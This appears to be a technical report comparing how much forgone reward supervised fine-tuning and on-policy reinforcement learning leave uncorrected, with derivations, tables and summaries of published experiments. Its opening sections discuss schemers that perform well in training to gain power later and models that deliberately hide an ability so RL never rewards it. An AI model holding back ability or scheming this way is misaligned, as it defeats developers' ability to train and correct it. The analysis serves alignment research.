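# Supervised fine-tuning and on-policy reinforcement learning: how much forgone reward each leaves uncorrected

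## What training slack is, and two ways of training a model

Training slack is the amount of reward a model can forgo without the training process changing it. A process with little slack soon changes a model that performs below its abilities. The term comes from debates about what advanced AI systems will want, where much depends on whether training would have corrected a system that held back.

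The amount of slack should depend on how the model is trained. Once a language model can produce fluent text, developers can train it further in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they take an example answer, called a demonstration, and adjust the model to make each piece of that answer more probable. In on-policy reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and developers adjust it to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This difference affects slack because RL can't score an answer that the model never writes, even if a developer knows that answer and could use it as a demonstration in SFT.

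### What one training step does

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It writes by drawing one token, appending it and starting again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

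The letter π stands for "policy", the RL term for a rule that selects actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, defines a language model's policy as a probability distribution over possible completions of a prompt. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the many numbers that make up the network. A gradient update changes those numbers slightly in the direction that most quickly improves some chosen quantity. Training consists of many such updates, and the methods differ in the quantity they improve.

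Pre-training, the first stage, trains the model to assign a high probability to each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. SFT keeps the same objective, as Lambert explains, but changes the data to carefully made examples of questions with good answers. Each SFT step takes a demonstration, computes how the logarithm of its probability would change with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to increase it. The demonstration's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and each token contributes separately to the adjustment. According to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, the model moves towards each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to write that token itself, so a token it would have written anyway hardly changes it. Researchers in robotics and control call the same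 procedure behavior cloning.

RL needs a reward, a number for how good an outcome is. Lambert's first example is a thermostat that reads the temperature of a room and switches the heater on or off. It earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the actions that earned reward become more frequent, until the thermostat heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm, without anyone having shown it the right action.

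With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature, and the action is the whole answer. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the model. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the rollout, from either a program that checks the answer or a second model that predicts what people would prefer. The reward is sparse when the whole attempt gets a single score, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.

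An on-policy RL step samples some rollouts from the current model, scores them, and moves the parameters along the average of

$$(r(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here *r* is the reward, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction that makes the rollout *y* more probable. The baseline *b* is often the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. If a model makes four attempts at a sum and gets one right, the right attempt has a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0, so its weight is +1. Each wrong attempt has a reward of 0 and a baseline of 1/3, so its weight is −1/3. The step raises the probability of the right attempt and lowers the probability of the other three, including any correct tokens in them. Thinking Machines gives the example of a model that wrongly answers 21 to a math question. The update moves the model away from that attempt but carries no information about whether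 it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake.

In this report, "on-policy" means that the current version of the model generates the rollouts. Lambert notes that some people who tune models on human preferences use the word more loosely, for text from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

The two steps are more similar mathematically than this description suggests. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) writes SFT as a form of RL with two changes: the text comes from the teacher instead of the current model, and every token has a weight of exactly 1. All the differences between the methods that matter for slack come from these changes. SFT gives full credit to text that the model might never have written, while on-policy RL gives credit or blame to text that it did write. Thinking Machines compare on-policy RL to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns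 the result of each game but nothing about the moves. They compare SFT to watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will seldom reach. The methods also differ in how much information they provide. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while this kind of RL provides a roughly constant amount per attempt.

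### Carlsmith's account of slack

In *On "slack" in training*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) asks how hard a training process pushes a model towards the maximum reward. He imagines two firms, one strict and one lax. The strict one is a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind in generating profits, so the employees who remain probably think about little except profits, or the profits their supervisors believe they are generating. At the lax firm, people drink martinis at lunch and pursue projects only loosely related to the business, and they keep their jobs as long as they bring in some profit some of the time. An outsider who knew only which firm someone worked for could infer much more about an employee of the strict one.

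This kind of inference is why slack matters to predictions about motives. The essay belongs to a longer work, Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), on whether training will produce "schemers", models that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that near-identical behavior can lead to very different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. Good behavior in training therefore doesn't show whether a model is a schemer, so people reason about which models the training process would have favored. A common objection to a predicted kind of model is that it would earn "less reward than would be possible given its capabilities". This objection is strong when slack is low but weak when slack is high, because training could then still produce models that earn less than the maximum. For example, a model trained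 to help scientists might acquire a general drive to satisfy its own curiosity, which would sometimes lead it away from the most helpful answer. Training with low slack would probably remove that drive, while training with high slack might leave it in place.

The differences in reward can be tiny. Carlsmith imagines a network that performs 10,000 serial steps on an input, and a schemer that uses ten of them to work out that it should play along. That is 0.1% of the computation it could have used to earn reward. A schemer can also have a simpler goal, which he roughly estimates would save at most about 0.0001% of a very large model's parameters. He thinks the lost computation outweighs this saving, but concedes that both could be negligible compared with factors such as how much space the model has for written reasoning or how early the developers stop training. An argument based on the 0.1%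 loss therefore works only if training responds to differences that small.

Carlsmith says that he has no good way of making the distinction much sharper, and that thinking in these terms may turn out to mislead. He leans towards preferring less slack, because it gives more confidence about what sort of model training will produce. Some people instead hope that slack will let a model end up honest even if its raters sometimes reward flattery or deceit. He suspects this is wishful thinking, because slack makes a model's goals less certain, which is a poor reason to expect the particular goals one would like it to have.

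Carlsmith tentatively suggests that pre-training leaves less slack than fine-tuning by RL, which is how it seemed to him at first glance, as things stood in 2023. He gives no argument for this. Experiments can test a similar claim, but his comparison is about pre-training, not SFT. Both apply a loss to every token, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) groups them together for that reason, in contrast to RL, which gives one score at the end of a rollout that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. But pre-training uses far more data than any fine-tuning run, and Carlsmith suggests that developers might reduce slack by training longer and on more data. If pre-training leaves little slack, its length may be part of the reason, and that part doesn't apply to SFT. The narrower claim that carries over to SFT is that training on every token of a good demonstration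 leaves less reward unearned than training on the model's own attempts.

### Reward forgone and reward out of reach

Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely, for whatever feedback signal drives the updates, which lets him speak of slack in pre-training. That definition is too loose for comparing SFT with RL, because the signal in SFT is the match with a demonstration and the signal in RL is a score, and a shortfall in one can't be compared directly with a shortfall in the other. The solution is to grade both models on the same task with the same reward, even though SFT doesn't use that reward during training. Measured this way, SFT can push very hard in the wrong direction. If the demonstrations are mediocre, strict imitation produces a mediocre model, and a model capable of better gives up reward because the training worked.

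A policy's expected reward, *J*(π), can fall short of the best that any policy could achieve, *J*\*, because the model lacks some ability or because it doesn't make full use of the abilities it has. For example, a model might answer 60% of a set of questions correctly when it replies offhand, but already be able to answer 90% correctly by working through each one in writing. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the model's expected reward is 0.40 below a perfect score. Inability accounts for 0.10 of that, and the other 0.30 is forgone reward, which is the best expected reward that the model's abilities allow minus the expected reward it earns.

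Only the second quantity matters for slack. A model that scores as well as its abilities allow has forgone no reward, even if its score is low, and a training process that fails to improve it further is not slack in Carlsmith's sense. However, it is hard to determine how high a score a model's abilities allow. Experimenters know this in constructed cases because they built the ability into the model. For an ordinary model, the best score anyone has obtained by prompting gives only a lower limit. Further training is an ambiguous test because it can teach a new ability as well as bring out an existing one. Much of the imprecision Carlsmith warns about arises here.

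A model can also have the wrong goal without forgoing any reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins, in environments where coins are the only gold things. A model with the goal of getting gold coins and a model with the goal of getting gold things will then collect the same coins and earn the same reward. More pressure towards maximum reward can't favor one over the other, since both already earn the maximum. Learning a goal that fits the training inputs but differs from the intended goal elsewhere is called misgeneralization. A lax training process can also produce models that lose reward on the training inputs themselves, such as one that sometimes goes after red things instead, or one that hesitates before going for the coins.

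Misgeneralization therefore needs a different fix. If the developers add a situation in which gold cupcakes are easier to reach than gold coins, the model that goes for anything gold will choose the cupcakes and lose reward. The strictness of training matters only once there is such a shortfall to correct. Forgone reward depends on the training inputs, so if those include no gold cupcakes, a value of zero doesn't show how the model would respond to one.

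### Behavior that never appears

On-policy RL can leave reward unearned because a better behavior never appears in the rollouts. This is easily confused with a more familiar problem, that a bad behavior appears only occasionally. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) examines the more familiar problem. When a bad output appears in a rollout, RL penalizes it directly. When it doesn't appear, its probability falls only indirectly, because other outputs become more probable or because the model generalizes from similar outputs that were penalized. As training makes the bad output rarer, direct corrections also become rarer.

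A deliberately tiny experiment shows the effect. A small model, DistilGPT2, continues the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplies the reward. Because the outputs are so short, the experimenters can calculate the total probability of outputs containing a word from a list of mostly swear words, instead of estimating it from samples. Two standard RL methods reduce that probability quickly at first and then hardly any further. A method that searches for bad outputs and makes them less likely reduces it much more. Yet all the methods end with nearly the same average reward.

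That last result matters most for slack. If a model produces a bad output once in a million attempts, its expected reward falls by only about a millionth of the penalty, so the correction is weak but little reward is lost. (Such failures can still be dangerous, since, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a product with billions of queries will run into them regularly.) When the model almost never produces a good behavior, the correction is just as weak, but the loss is close to its maximum. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and a model that could always succeed does so once in a million attempts. It forgoes nearly all the reward, and nearly every batch of rollouts contains nothing for RL to reinforce.

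A demonstration avoids this problem if somebody can write one. Carlsmith makes this point about models that might deliberately hide an ability. If developers can check a solution but cannot produce one, such a model could avoid ever showing them the behavior they would reward. Developers who know how to do the task can train the model to do what it should have done.

From here on, the measure is the reward gap that remains after a given amount of training. The amount matters because a gap that is wide after a thousand updates may close after a million. Carlsmith observes that evolution has likewise left humans far from maximizing their genetic fitness, but that much longer selection might produce creatures that pursue it more actively. The amount of training has no neutral unit, since a demonstration takes the labor of someone who can do the task and a rollout takes computation. How the gap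 changes during training also matters. A gap that has stayed at 0.30 from the start is slack if the model is able to do better, whereas a gap that fell from 0.90 to 0.30 over the last hundred updates shows that training is still changing the model quickly.

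## One question with one rewarded answer

A short calculation gives the reward gap that remains after any amount of training on the simplest possible task. A model gets one question and picks one of two single-token answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. It picks the rewarded answer with probability *p*, so its expected reward is also *p*. If the model is able to give either answer and merely leans towards one, the best expected reward its abilities allow is 1, so it forgoes 1 − *p*.

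### The push on the log-odds

A language model's token probabilities come from scores, which a function called the softmax converts so that they add up to 1. With two possible answers, only the difference between their scores matters. This difference is the log-odds of the rewarded answer:

$$z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Log-odds of 0 mean that *p* is 0.5, and log-odds of −9.2 mean that *p* is 0.0001. Suppose training can change only the log-odds, *z*. Each step then moves *z* in proportion to the derivative, with respect to *z*, of the quantity the method improves. This derivative is the push on the log-odds.

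SFT on a demonstration of the rewarded answer improves the logarithm of *p*, so its push is

$$\frac{d\log p}{dz} = 1-p$$

RL improves the expected reward, which here is *p* itself, so its expected push is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

Averaging over rollouts gives the same result. With probability *p* the model samples the rewarded answer, which has a weight of 1 − *b* for a fixed baseline *b*. Its log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − *p* as *z* increases. With probability 1 − *p* the model samples the other answer, which has a weight of −*b* and a log-probability that changes at a rate of −*p*. The average is

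$$p(1-b)(1-p) + (1-p)(-b)(-p) = p(1-p)$$

and the baseline cancels out. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, take much the same route, although their *p* is the probability of the wrong answer.

| Probability *p* of the rewarded answer | SFT push, 1 − *p* | Expected RL push, *p*(1 − *p*), rounded | SFT push ÷ RL push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 100 |
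| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

RL's push is exactly *p* times SFT's. With a baseline of 0, a successful rollout moves *z* by the same amount as the demonstration, because the text is the same, and a failed rollout doesn't move it at all. RL therefore makes SFT's update on a fraction *p* of its attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more general version, which also covers models that write out their reasoning before answering. The gradient of log *p* is 1/*p* times the gradient of *p*, and it equals the average update from successful rollouts alone.

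Near *p* = 1 the factor hardly matters. At *p* = 0.99 the pushes are 0.01 and 0.0099, so a model that usually gives the rewarded answer learns almost equally fast with either method. The methods differ much more when the rewarded answer is rare. The factor also affects which questions dominate when a model trains on many at once. SFT pushes about twice as hard on a question with *p* = 0.0001 as on one with *p* = 0.5, whereas RL pushes about 2,500 times as hard on the second as on the first.

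Punishing the wrong answer, which appears in nearly every rollout, would make up little of the difference for RL. If the wrong answer earned −1, each failure would raise the log-odds by only *p*, which is 0.0001 in the third row of the table. When one answer already has nearly all the probability, a small change in its score hardly alters that probability. A person who knew there were only two answers could identify the right one after a single failure, but a gradient step can't make that inference because it depends only on the local slope, which is nearly zero here.

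*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) solves a version of this case in which the two scores are separate parameters and the rewards are 1 and −1. The push on the log-odds is 2(1 − *p*) for SFT and 4*p*(1 − *p*) for RL. Both double because both scores move, and the RL push doubles again because the rewards are twice as far apart. The RL push is 2*p* times the SFT push, so it still weakens relative to SFT as *p* falls. The paper's equations give the same ratio for any number of equally likely wrong answers.

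### The time it takes to reach one half

With very small steps, training approximates a continuous motion in which *z* changes at a rate equal to the push. At a learning rate of 1, a constant push of 1 would raise the log-odds by 1 per unit of training time. The time needed to bring *p* from a low starting value up to one half, where *z* = 0, is then the integral of one over the push. For SFT, starting from log-odds of *z*₀, this is

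$$t_{\text{SFT}} = \int_{z_0}^{0}\left(1+e^{z}\right)dz = 1 - z_0 - e^{z_0}$$

and for RL it is

$$t_{\text{RL}} = \int_{z_0}^{0}\left(e^{-z}+2+e^{z}\right)dz = e^{-z_0} - 2z_0 - e^{z_0}$$

If *p* starts at 0.0001, *z*₀ is −9.21, so SFT takes about 10 units of time and RL takes about 10,017. SFT's time grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, and RL's grows with 1/*p* itself. If *p* starts at one in a million, SFT takes about 15 units and RL about a million. With the two separate scores and wider rewards that Razin and colleagues use, the times from 0.0001 are about 5 and 2,500, so the ratio is smaller but the pattern is the same.

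RL spends most of this time near the start. It needs about 9,005 units to raise *p* from 0.0001 to 0.001, another 905 to reach 0.01, and only 108 more to reach 0.5. Developers who stopped the run after 9,000 units would find a model that still forwent 99.9% of the reward, and could easily conclude that training wasn't working. The two methods take nearly the same time to raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.99, with SFT needing 103 units and RL 108.

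Some RL algorithms give extra weight to rare successes. The widely used GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each question and divides their weights by the standard deviation of their rewards, which is small when successes are rare. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, this changes the push to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*) and shortens the run from 10,017 units to about 200. But the equations use the true standard deviation, which a group can estimate only if it is large enough to contain some successes. With eight rollouts per question and *p* = 0.0001, the division multiplies the expected push by only about 2.6.

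### Rollouts that contain no success

The expected push is an average over infinitely many rollouts, but a real run has a limited number. The chance that *N* independent rollouts include at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Eight rollouts will almost certainly include a success at *p* = 0.5. The chance falls to 7.7% at *p* = 0.01 and 0.08% at *p* = 0.0001. For an even chance of at least one success, developers need 69 rollouts at *p* = 0.01, about 6,900 at 0.0001 and about 690,000 at one in a million.

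This makes training much less smooth than the calculation suggests. At *p* = 0.0001 and with a baseline of 0, the expected increase in *z* is about 0.0001 per rollout, but *z* actually stays the same for 10,000 rollouts on average, until a single success raises it by almost 1 and multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the run ends before the first success, the model is unchanged, and a higher learning rate would have made no difference.

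A tiny expected gradient is an obstacle to RL even when sampling isn't a problem. Razin and colleagues showed this with small networks that classified images or pairs of sentences. These tasks have so few labels that the researchers could compute the expected gradient exactly, using the reward for every label. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then, for a tenth of the examples, they rewarded only a label outside that set. RL failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while SFT quickly reached the maximum. This fits their general theorem that the expected gradient for an input vanishes when its rewards hardly vary.

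*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a remedy for the small average, which is to divide the summed updates by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts. A lone success then counts in full, however many failures surround it. A batch without any success still produces no update, so the expected gradient is the gradient of log *p* multiplied by the chance of at least one success, as *ANCORA* (2026) points out. In the two-answer case the push is therefore

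$$\left[1-(1-p)^N\right](1-p)$$

With one rollout, this is the ordinary RL push, and as *N* grows it approaches the SFT push. At *p* = 0.0001, eight rollouts give a push of 0.0008 and 10,000 rollouts give 0.63. The remedy makes full use of rare successes but can't produce them, so getting close to SFT still takes thousands of rollouts per step. *SERA* (2026) derives the same factor, with *N* − 1 in place of *N*, for a version with a baseline. Its method keeps the total number of rollouts fixed and gives more of them to the questions with the lowest success probability.

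If *p* is exactly 0, more sampling doesn't help. Rad and colleagues call this a trap that RL can't escape, and conclude that RL can't reliably extend a model's abilities beyond what it could already produce. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly 0, so the expected gradient always has some probability to amplify, but in a finite run one in a trillion has the same effect as zero. The practical threshold can be far higher. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), a model that started near 3.5% learned its target after a plateau, while one that started near 0.5% never did.

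### A penalty for leaving the reference model

With unlimited time and exact gradients, RL in this task always ends at *p* = 1. Developers often add a penalty that changes the endpoint. To keep the model's text fluent and discourage it from exploiting flaws in the reward, they penalize it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. The size of the penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the reference model gives the rewarded answer with probability *q*, RL now improves

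$$p - \beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

Differentiating this with respect to *z* gives the new push,

$$p(1-p)\left[1-\beta\,(z-z_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

where *z*ref is the log-odds under the reference model. The first part is the ordinary RL push. The part in brackets starts at 1 and shrinks as *z* rises, reaching 0 once the log-odds have risen by 1/β. Training stops there, so the final odds are the reference odds times a fixed factor:

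$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{1/\beta}$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the general form of the best policy for any number of answers. This policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose the reference probability is one in a million. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and *p* ends near 2%. The model forgoes 98% of the reward, and longer training won't change that, since Rad and colleagues show that the penalty gives training a single stable point. With β = 0.05, the factor is *e*²⁰, or about 485 million, and *p* ends at about 99.8%. Halving β has such a large effect because β is in the exponent of this factor. At β ≈ 0.072, *p* ends at one half.

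A model that has reached this resting point is hard to tell from one on a long plateau by the reward curve alone, because the reward barely changes in either case, although only the plateau will end. The same distinction matters when researchers judge an algorithm by its results on the penalized objective. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), which studies repeated choices among a fixed set of options, notes that an algorithm that does well on that objective may not do as well on ordinary reward.

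The practical effect depends on β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give 0.001 as an example of a low value. At that value, the penalty has practically no effect on the endpoint in this task. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports GRPO runs on mathematics problems with β = 0.04, once the default in a popular training library. The larger penalty delayed a collapse in training but substantially lowered accuracy. At β = 0.04, the formula still multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by about 72 billion, enough to make even a one-in-a-million answer nearly certain. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the formula applies only roughly, but the factor is so large that the endpoint probably doesn't explain the lower accuracy. *PrAg-PO* attributes the loss to restricted exploration, which seems more plausible.

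The penalty is also optional, and it would limit SFT too. If developers added the same penalty to SFT, with β = 0.1 and a reference probability of one in a million, *p* would end at about 69%. This is much higher than the 2% RL reaches with the penalty, because the factor *p* shrinks the penalty's gradient when the answer is rare but doesn't shrink SFT's own gradient. SFT without the penalty wouldn't have the remaining gap.

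### What the demonstration adds

All these figures assume that the developers know the right answer and use it as the SFT demonstration, while RL starts with only a way of scoring answers. SFT is faster because its example contains the right answer, not because it gives feedback on more tokens. Each answer is one token long, so both methods get one signal per example.

Developers who have only a checker would need to find that answer first. They could use a form of rejection fine-tuning, sampling from the model until it succeeds and then using the successful rollout as a demonstration for ten units of SFT. The sampling takes 10,000 rollouts on average at *p* = 0.0001, so the total is about 10,010 units, almost the same as the 10,017 that RL needs with one rollout per unit. At lower learning rates, rejection fine-tuning has the advantage because developers can reuse one success for many small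 updates, while on-policy RL has to sample a new success for each one. In either case, the search takes thousands of rollouts that developers with a demonstration would not need.

For longer answers, the density of the feedback also matters. If the right answer is a four-digit code and the model guesses every digit at random, it has a one in ten chance of getting each digit right and a one in 10,000 chance of getting the whole code. If the log-odds of each correct digit is a separate parameter, a demonstration of the code pushes on each parameter by 0.9, while RL with a reward for the complete code pushes on each by only 0.00009. Rewarding each correct digit separately raises the RL push to 0.09, which is 1,000 times stronger, without revealing the code. The push from a demonstration is still ten times stronger than that, because a demonstration shows the model the correct digit, while under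 RL the model has to guess it.

The difference can also be measured in bits, the standard unit of information. RL provides a roughly constant amount per attempt, about 1 bit, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a library for training language models. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit, and reaches that maximum only when success and failure are equally likely. An attempt at the four-digit code provides about 0.0015 bits on average because it is almost certain to fail, while reading the code provides 13.3 bits.

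The calculation further assumes that the demonstration is correct. If one demonstration in ten shows the wrong answer, the average SFT push becomes

$$0.9(1-p) - 0.1p = 0.9 - p$$

This reaches zero at *p* = 0.9, so SFT leaves a reward gap of 0.1 that longer training won't close. The equivalent fault in RL is a checker that gives the wrong score one time in ten. The right answer then earns 0.9 on average and the wrong answer earns 0.1, so the expected push falls to 0.8*p*(1 − *p*). This slows training but still takes *p* to 1.

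Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO, provided the checker does better than chance. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. With an accurate checker, the model solved 20.8% of new problems on the first attempt. When the checker passed 20% of wrong programs and failed 10% of correct ones, the model solved 18.6%. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to show whether the model with the faulty checker would have caught up.

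## Text-generation tasks trained with labels and with rewards

In an early direct comparison from 2023, Razin and colleagues trained the same small language models on seven text-generation tasks, once with SFT and once with RL. The gap from the two-answer calculation also appeared in these models, which write whole sentences. On one question-answering task, SFT more than quadrupled the reward, while RL left it unchanged.

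### The same models on seven tasks

The tasks come from GRUE, a benchmark for RL on language models introduced in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022). Each dataset supplies inputs, example outputs and an automatic reward. Razin and colleagues used GPT-2 for conversation and film reviews, and T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, for the other five tasks. For RL, they used PPO, which limits how much one round of updates can change the model.

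On six datasets, the reward measures how closely the wording of an output matches a reference text. SFT trains the model to reproduce these references, while RL uses them only to compute the reward. On the seventh dataset, IMDB, a classifier scores how positive the text is. The table gives the average reward on inputs outside the training set.

| Dataset and task | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
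|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA: answer a question about a story | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.537 |
| ToTTo: describe a table in one sentence | 0.036 | 0.144 | 0.443 |
| CommonGen: write a sentence using given concepts | 0.179 | 0.206 | 0.308 |
| IWSLT 2017: translate | 0.307 | 0.299 | 0.337 |
| CNN/Daily Mail: summarize a news article | 0.255 | 0.284 | 0.308 |
| DailyDialog: reply in a conversation | 0.190 | 0.222 | 0.180 |
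| IMDB: continue a film review positively | 0.498 | 0.565 | 0.547 |

SFT did better on five datasets and RL on two. On DailyDialog, the model scored lower after SFT than before training. A conversation allows many good replies, and learning to imitate the recorded ones evidently didn't help the model match the reference reply in a new conversation. The same starting model reached 0.222 with RL, so SFT probably left at least 0.04 of reward unearned.

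The translation result has a different cause from the others. RL raised the reward on the training inputs from 0.175 to 0.239, above SFT's 0.226, but the improvement didn't carry over to new sentences. On NarrativeQA, RL didn't improve the reward even on the training inputs, where it fell from 0.110 to 0.102.

### A bound on the RL gradient

Razin and colleagues explain the failures with a theorem about single inputs. Let *V*(*x*) be the model's expected reward on input *x*, and let σ(*x*) be the standard deviation of the reward across the outputs the model might write. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

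$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

Here *L* is the length of the output in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the token scores can respond to a change in the parameters. The average reward doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a model whose outputs are all equally bad gets as little gradient as one whose outputs are all equally good.

If every output earned the average reward, shifting probability between outputs would not change the expected reward, because probabilities add up to 1, and the gradient would be zero. The proof handles small and large deviations from the average separately, using a threshold *c*. Outputs whose reward is within *c* of the average contribute at most 2*L*γ*c* to the gradient. Outputs further away can each contribute more, but their total probability is at most σ²/*c*² by Chebyshev's inequality, so together they contribute at most 4*L*γσ²/*c*².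 Setting *c* = σ^(2/3) makes the two limits 2*L*γσ^(2/3) and 4*L*γσ^(2/3), which add up to the bound.

The bound is loose. In the two-answer task with *p* = 0.0001, σ is about 0.01 and the bound on the gradient is 0.28, but the actual push, which equals σ² in this task, is 0.0001. So a small spread guarantees a weak gradient, but the gradient can be weak even when the spread is large.

SFT has no equivalent limit, because its gradient doesn't depend on the rewards of the model's own outputs. The usual refinements of RL don't remove the bound. PPO's gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each iteration. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so an input with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing to the update compared with the others.

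### Inputs with uniformly low rewards

To measure how often this happens, the researchers sampled ten outputs for each of 5,000 training inputs per dataset. NarrativeQA and ToTTo had many inputs with a low average reward and almost no spread, and CommonGen had a noticeable number. RL also fell furthest behind SFT on these datasets. The researchers read the outputs and found that the pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task. If the right answer doesn't resemble a natural continuation, almost all outputs earn about the same low score, even with partial credit for matching words.

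Razin and colleagues then checked whether an input's initial spread predicted how much its average reward changed. The correlation was 0.48 for RL and 0.05 for SFT on NarrativeQA, and 0.46 for RL and 0.16 for SFT on ToTTo. On IMDB it was 0.72 for both methods, because most low-spread inputs already had a high reward and left little to gain. On the other four datasets, RL's correlation was higher than SFT's by 0.10 to 0.14.

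Some of the 0.48 may be measurement noise. An average over ten outputs is less precise when their rewards vary widely, so the measured change will tend to be larger on high-spread inputs even if training did nothing. On NarrativeQA, RL had almost no overall effect. The comparison between datasets avoids this problem, and RL did worse relative to SFT on datasets with more low-spread inputs. But that comparison has only seven points, and unfamiliar tasks differ from familiar ones in more than their reward spread. The researchers acknowledge that the RL runs might have failed because sampling gave poor estimates of the gradient. GRUE's standard setup also includes a KL penalty, which could have kept the model close to its original behavior of continuing the text.

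### RL with exact gradients

The experiments with small classifiers in the previous section had neither complication, because the researchers computed the expected gradient exactly and maximized the reward without a penalty. RL easily learned the 90% of examples on which the network already favored the rewarded label, but it did not reach a high reward on the other 10% within 5,000 passes through the data.

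In a variant, wrong labels received a reward of 0.5 instead of −1, so the network started with a fairly high average reward on the difficult examples. RL also stalled in this variant, as expected from the theorem.

The researchers also proved how the training times compare in a simplified case, a linear classifier that treats all wrong labels as equally likely and takes very small steps. The time until the right label becomes the most probable is

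$$t_{\text{RL}} = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad t_{\text{SFT}} = O\!\left(\log\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

RL's time grows at least as fast as 1/σ², while SFT's grows no faster than log(1/σ). With rewards of 1 and −1, σ² is about 4*p* when *p* is small, so the contrast is between 1/*p* and log(1/*p*), as in the two-answer task.

The proof assumes that the inputs have nothing in common, so learning about one never affects another. A language model shares its parameters across inputs, so succeeding on easy questions may make it more likely to succeed on hard ones. RL on language models could therefore leave a plateau sooner than the formula implies, although on NarrativeQA it didn't do so within the run.

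### Reward variance in larger models

The 2023 experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on models of up to 3 billion parameters, with reward models of up to 8 billion. It also proved the stronger result that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives are tiny as well as the gradient, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount therefore grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on the time is ten times longer.

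Their main experiment also comes closer to isolating the cause than the seven GRUE datasets do. They treated one high-quality reward model as the true reward and made a copy that ranked all outputs in the same order but gave them scores closer together. They also trained five less accurate reward models, which correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs. They then used each of these in RL on the same SFT-trained language model, Pythia-2.8B. RL with the compressed copy raised the true reward more slowly than RL with the less accurate reward models, even though the copy made no ranking errors. Across the runs, the initial variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward.

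When the researchers trained for long enough on an imperfect reward model, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. But the experiment shows that RL can leave reward unearned even when the model has been through SFT and the scoring ranks every answer correctly. A developer could recover some of that reward by changing only the reward function.

Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, derived the same square-root factor for GRPO as Rad and colleagues. To address rollouts that nearly all fail or nearly all succeed, they changed the SFT data used before RL, adding short passages in which the solver tries a step too early and turns back, or works out an intermediate result. This increased the gains from RL with both Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models.

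### What restored the signal

Razin and colleagues had already tried three cheaper fixes on NarrativeQA in 2023, and none of them beat the default RL run's training reward.

- Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times the default gave test rewards of 0.020, 0.048 and 0.012, all far below the default's 0.116. A higher rate enlarges every input's update, so the low-spread inputs still count for little.
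- A higher sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, gave 0.118 at best and 0.088 at worst.
- An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices random, gave 0.113 at the lowest setting and 0.013 at the highest.

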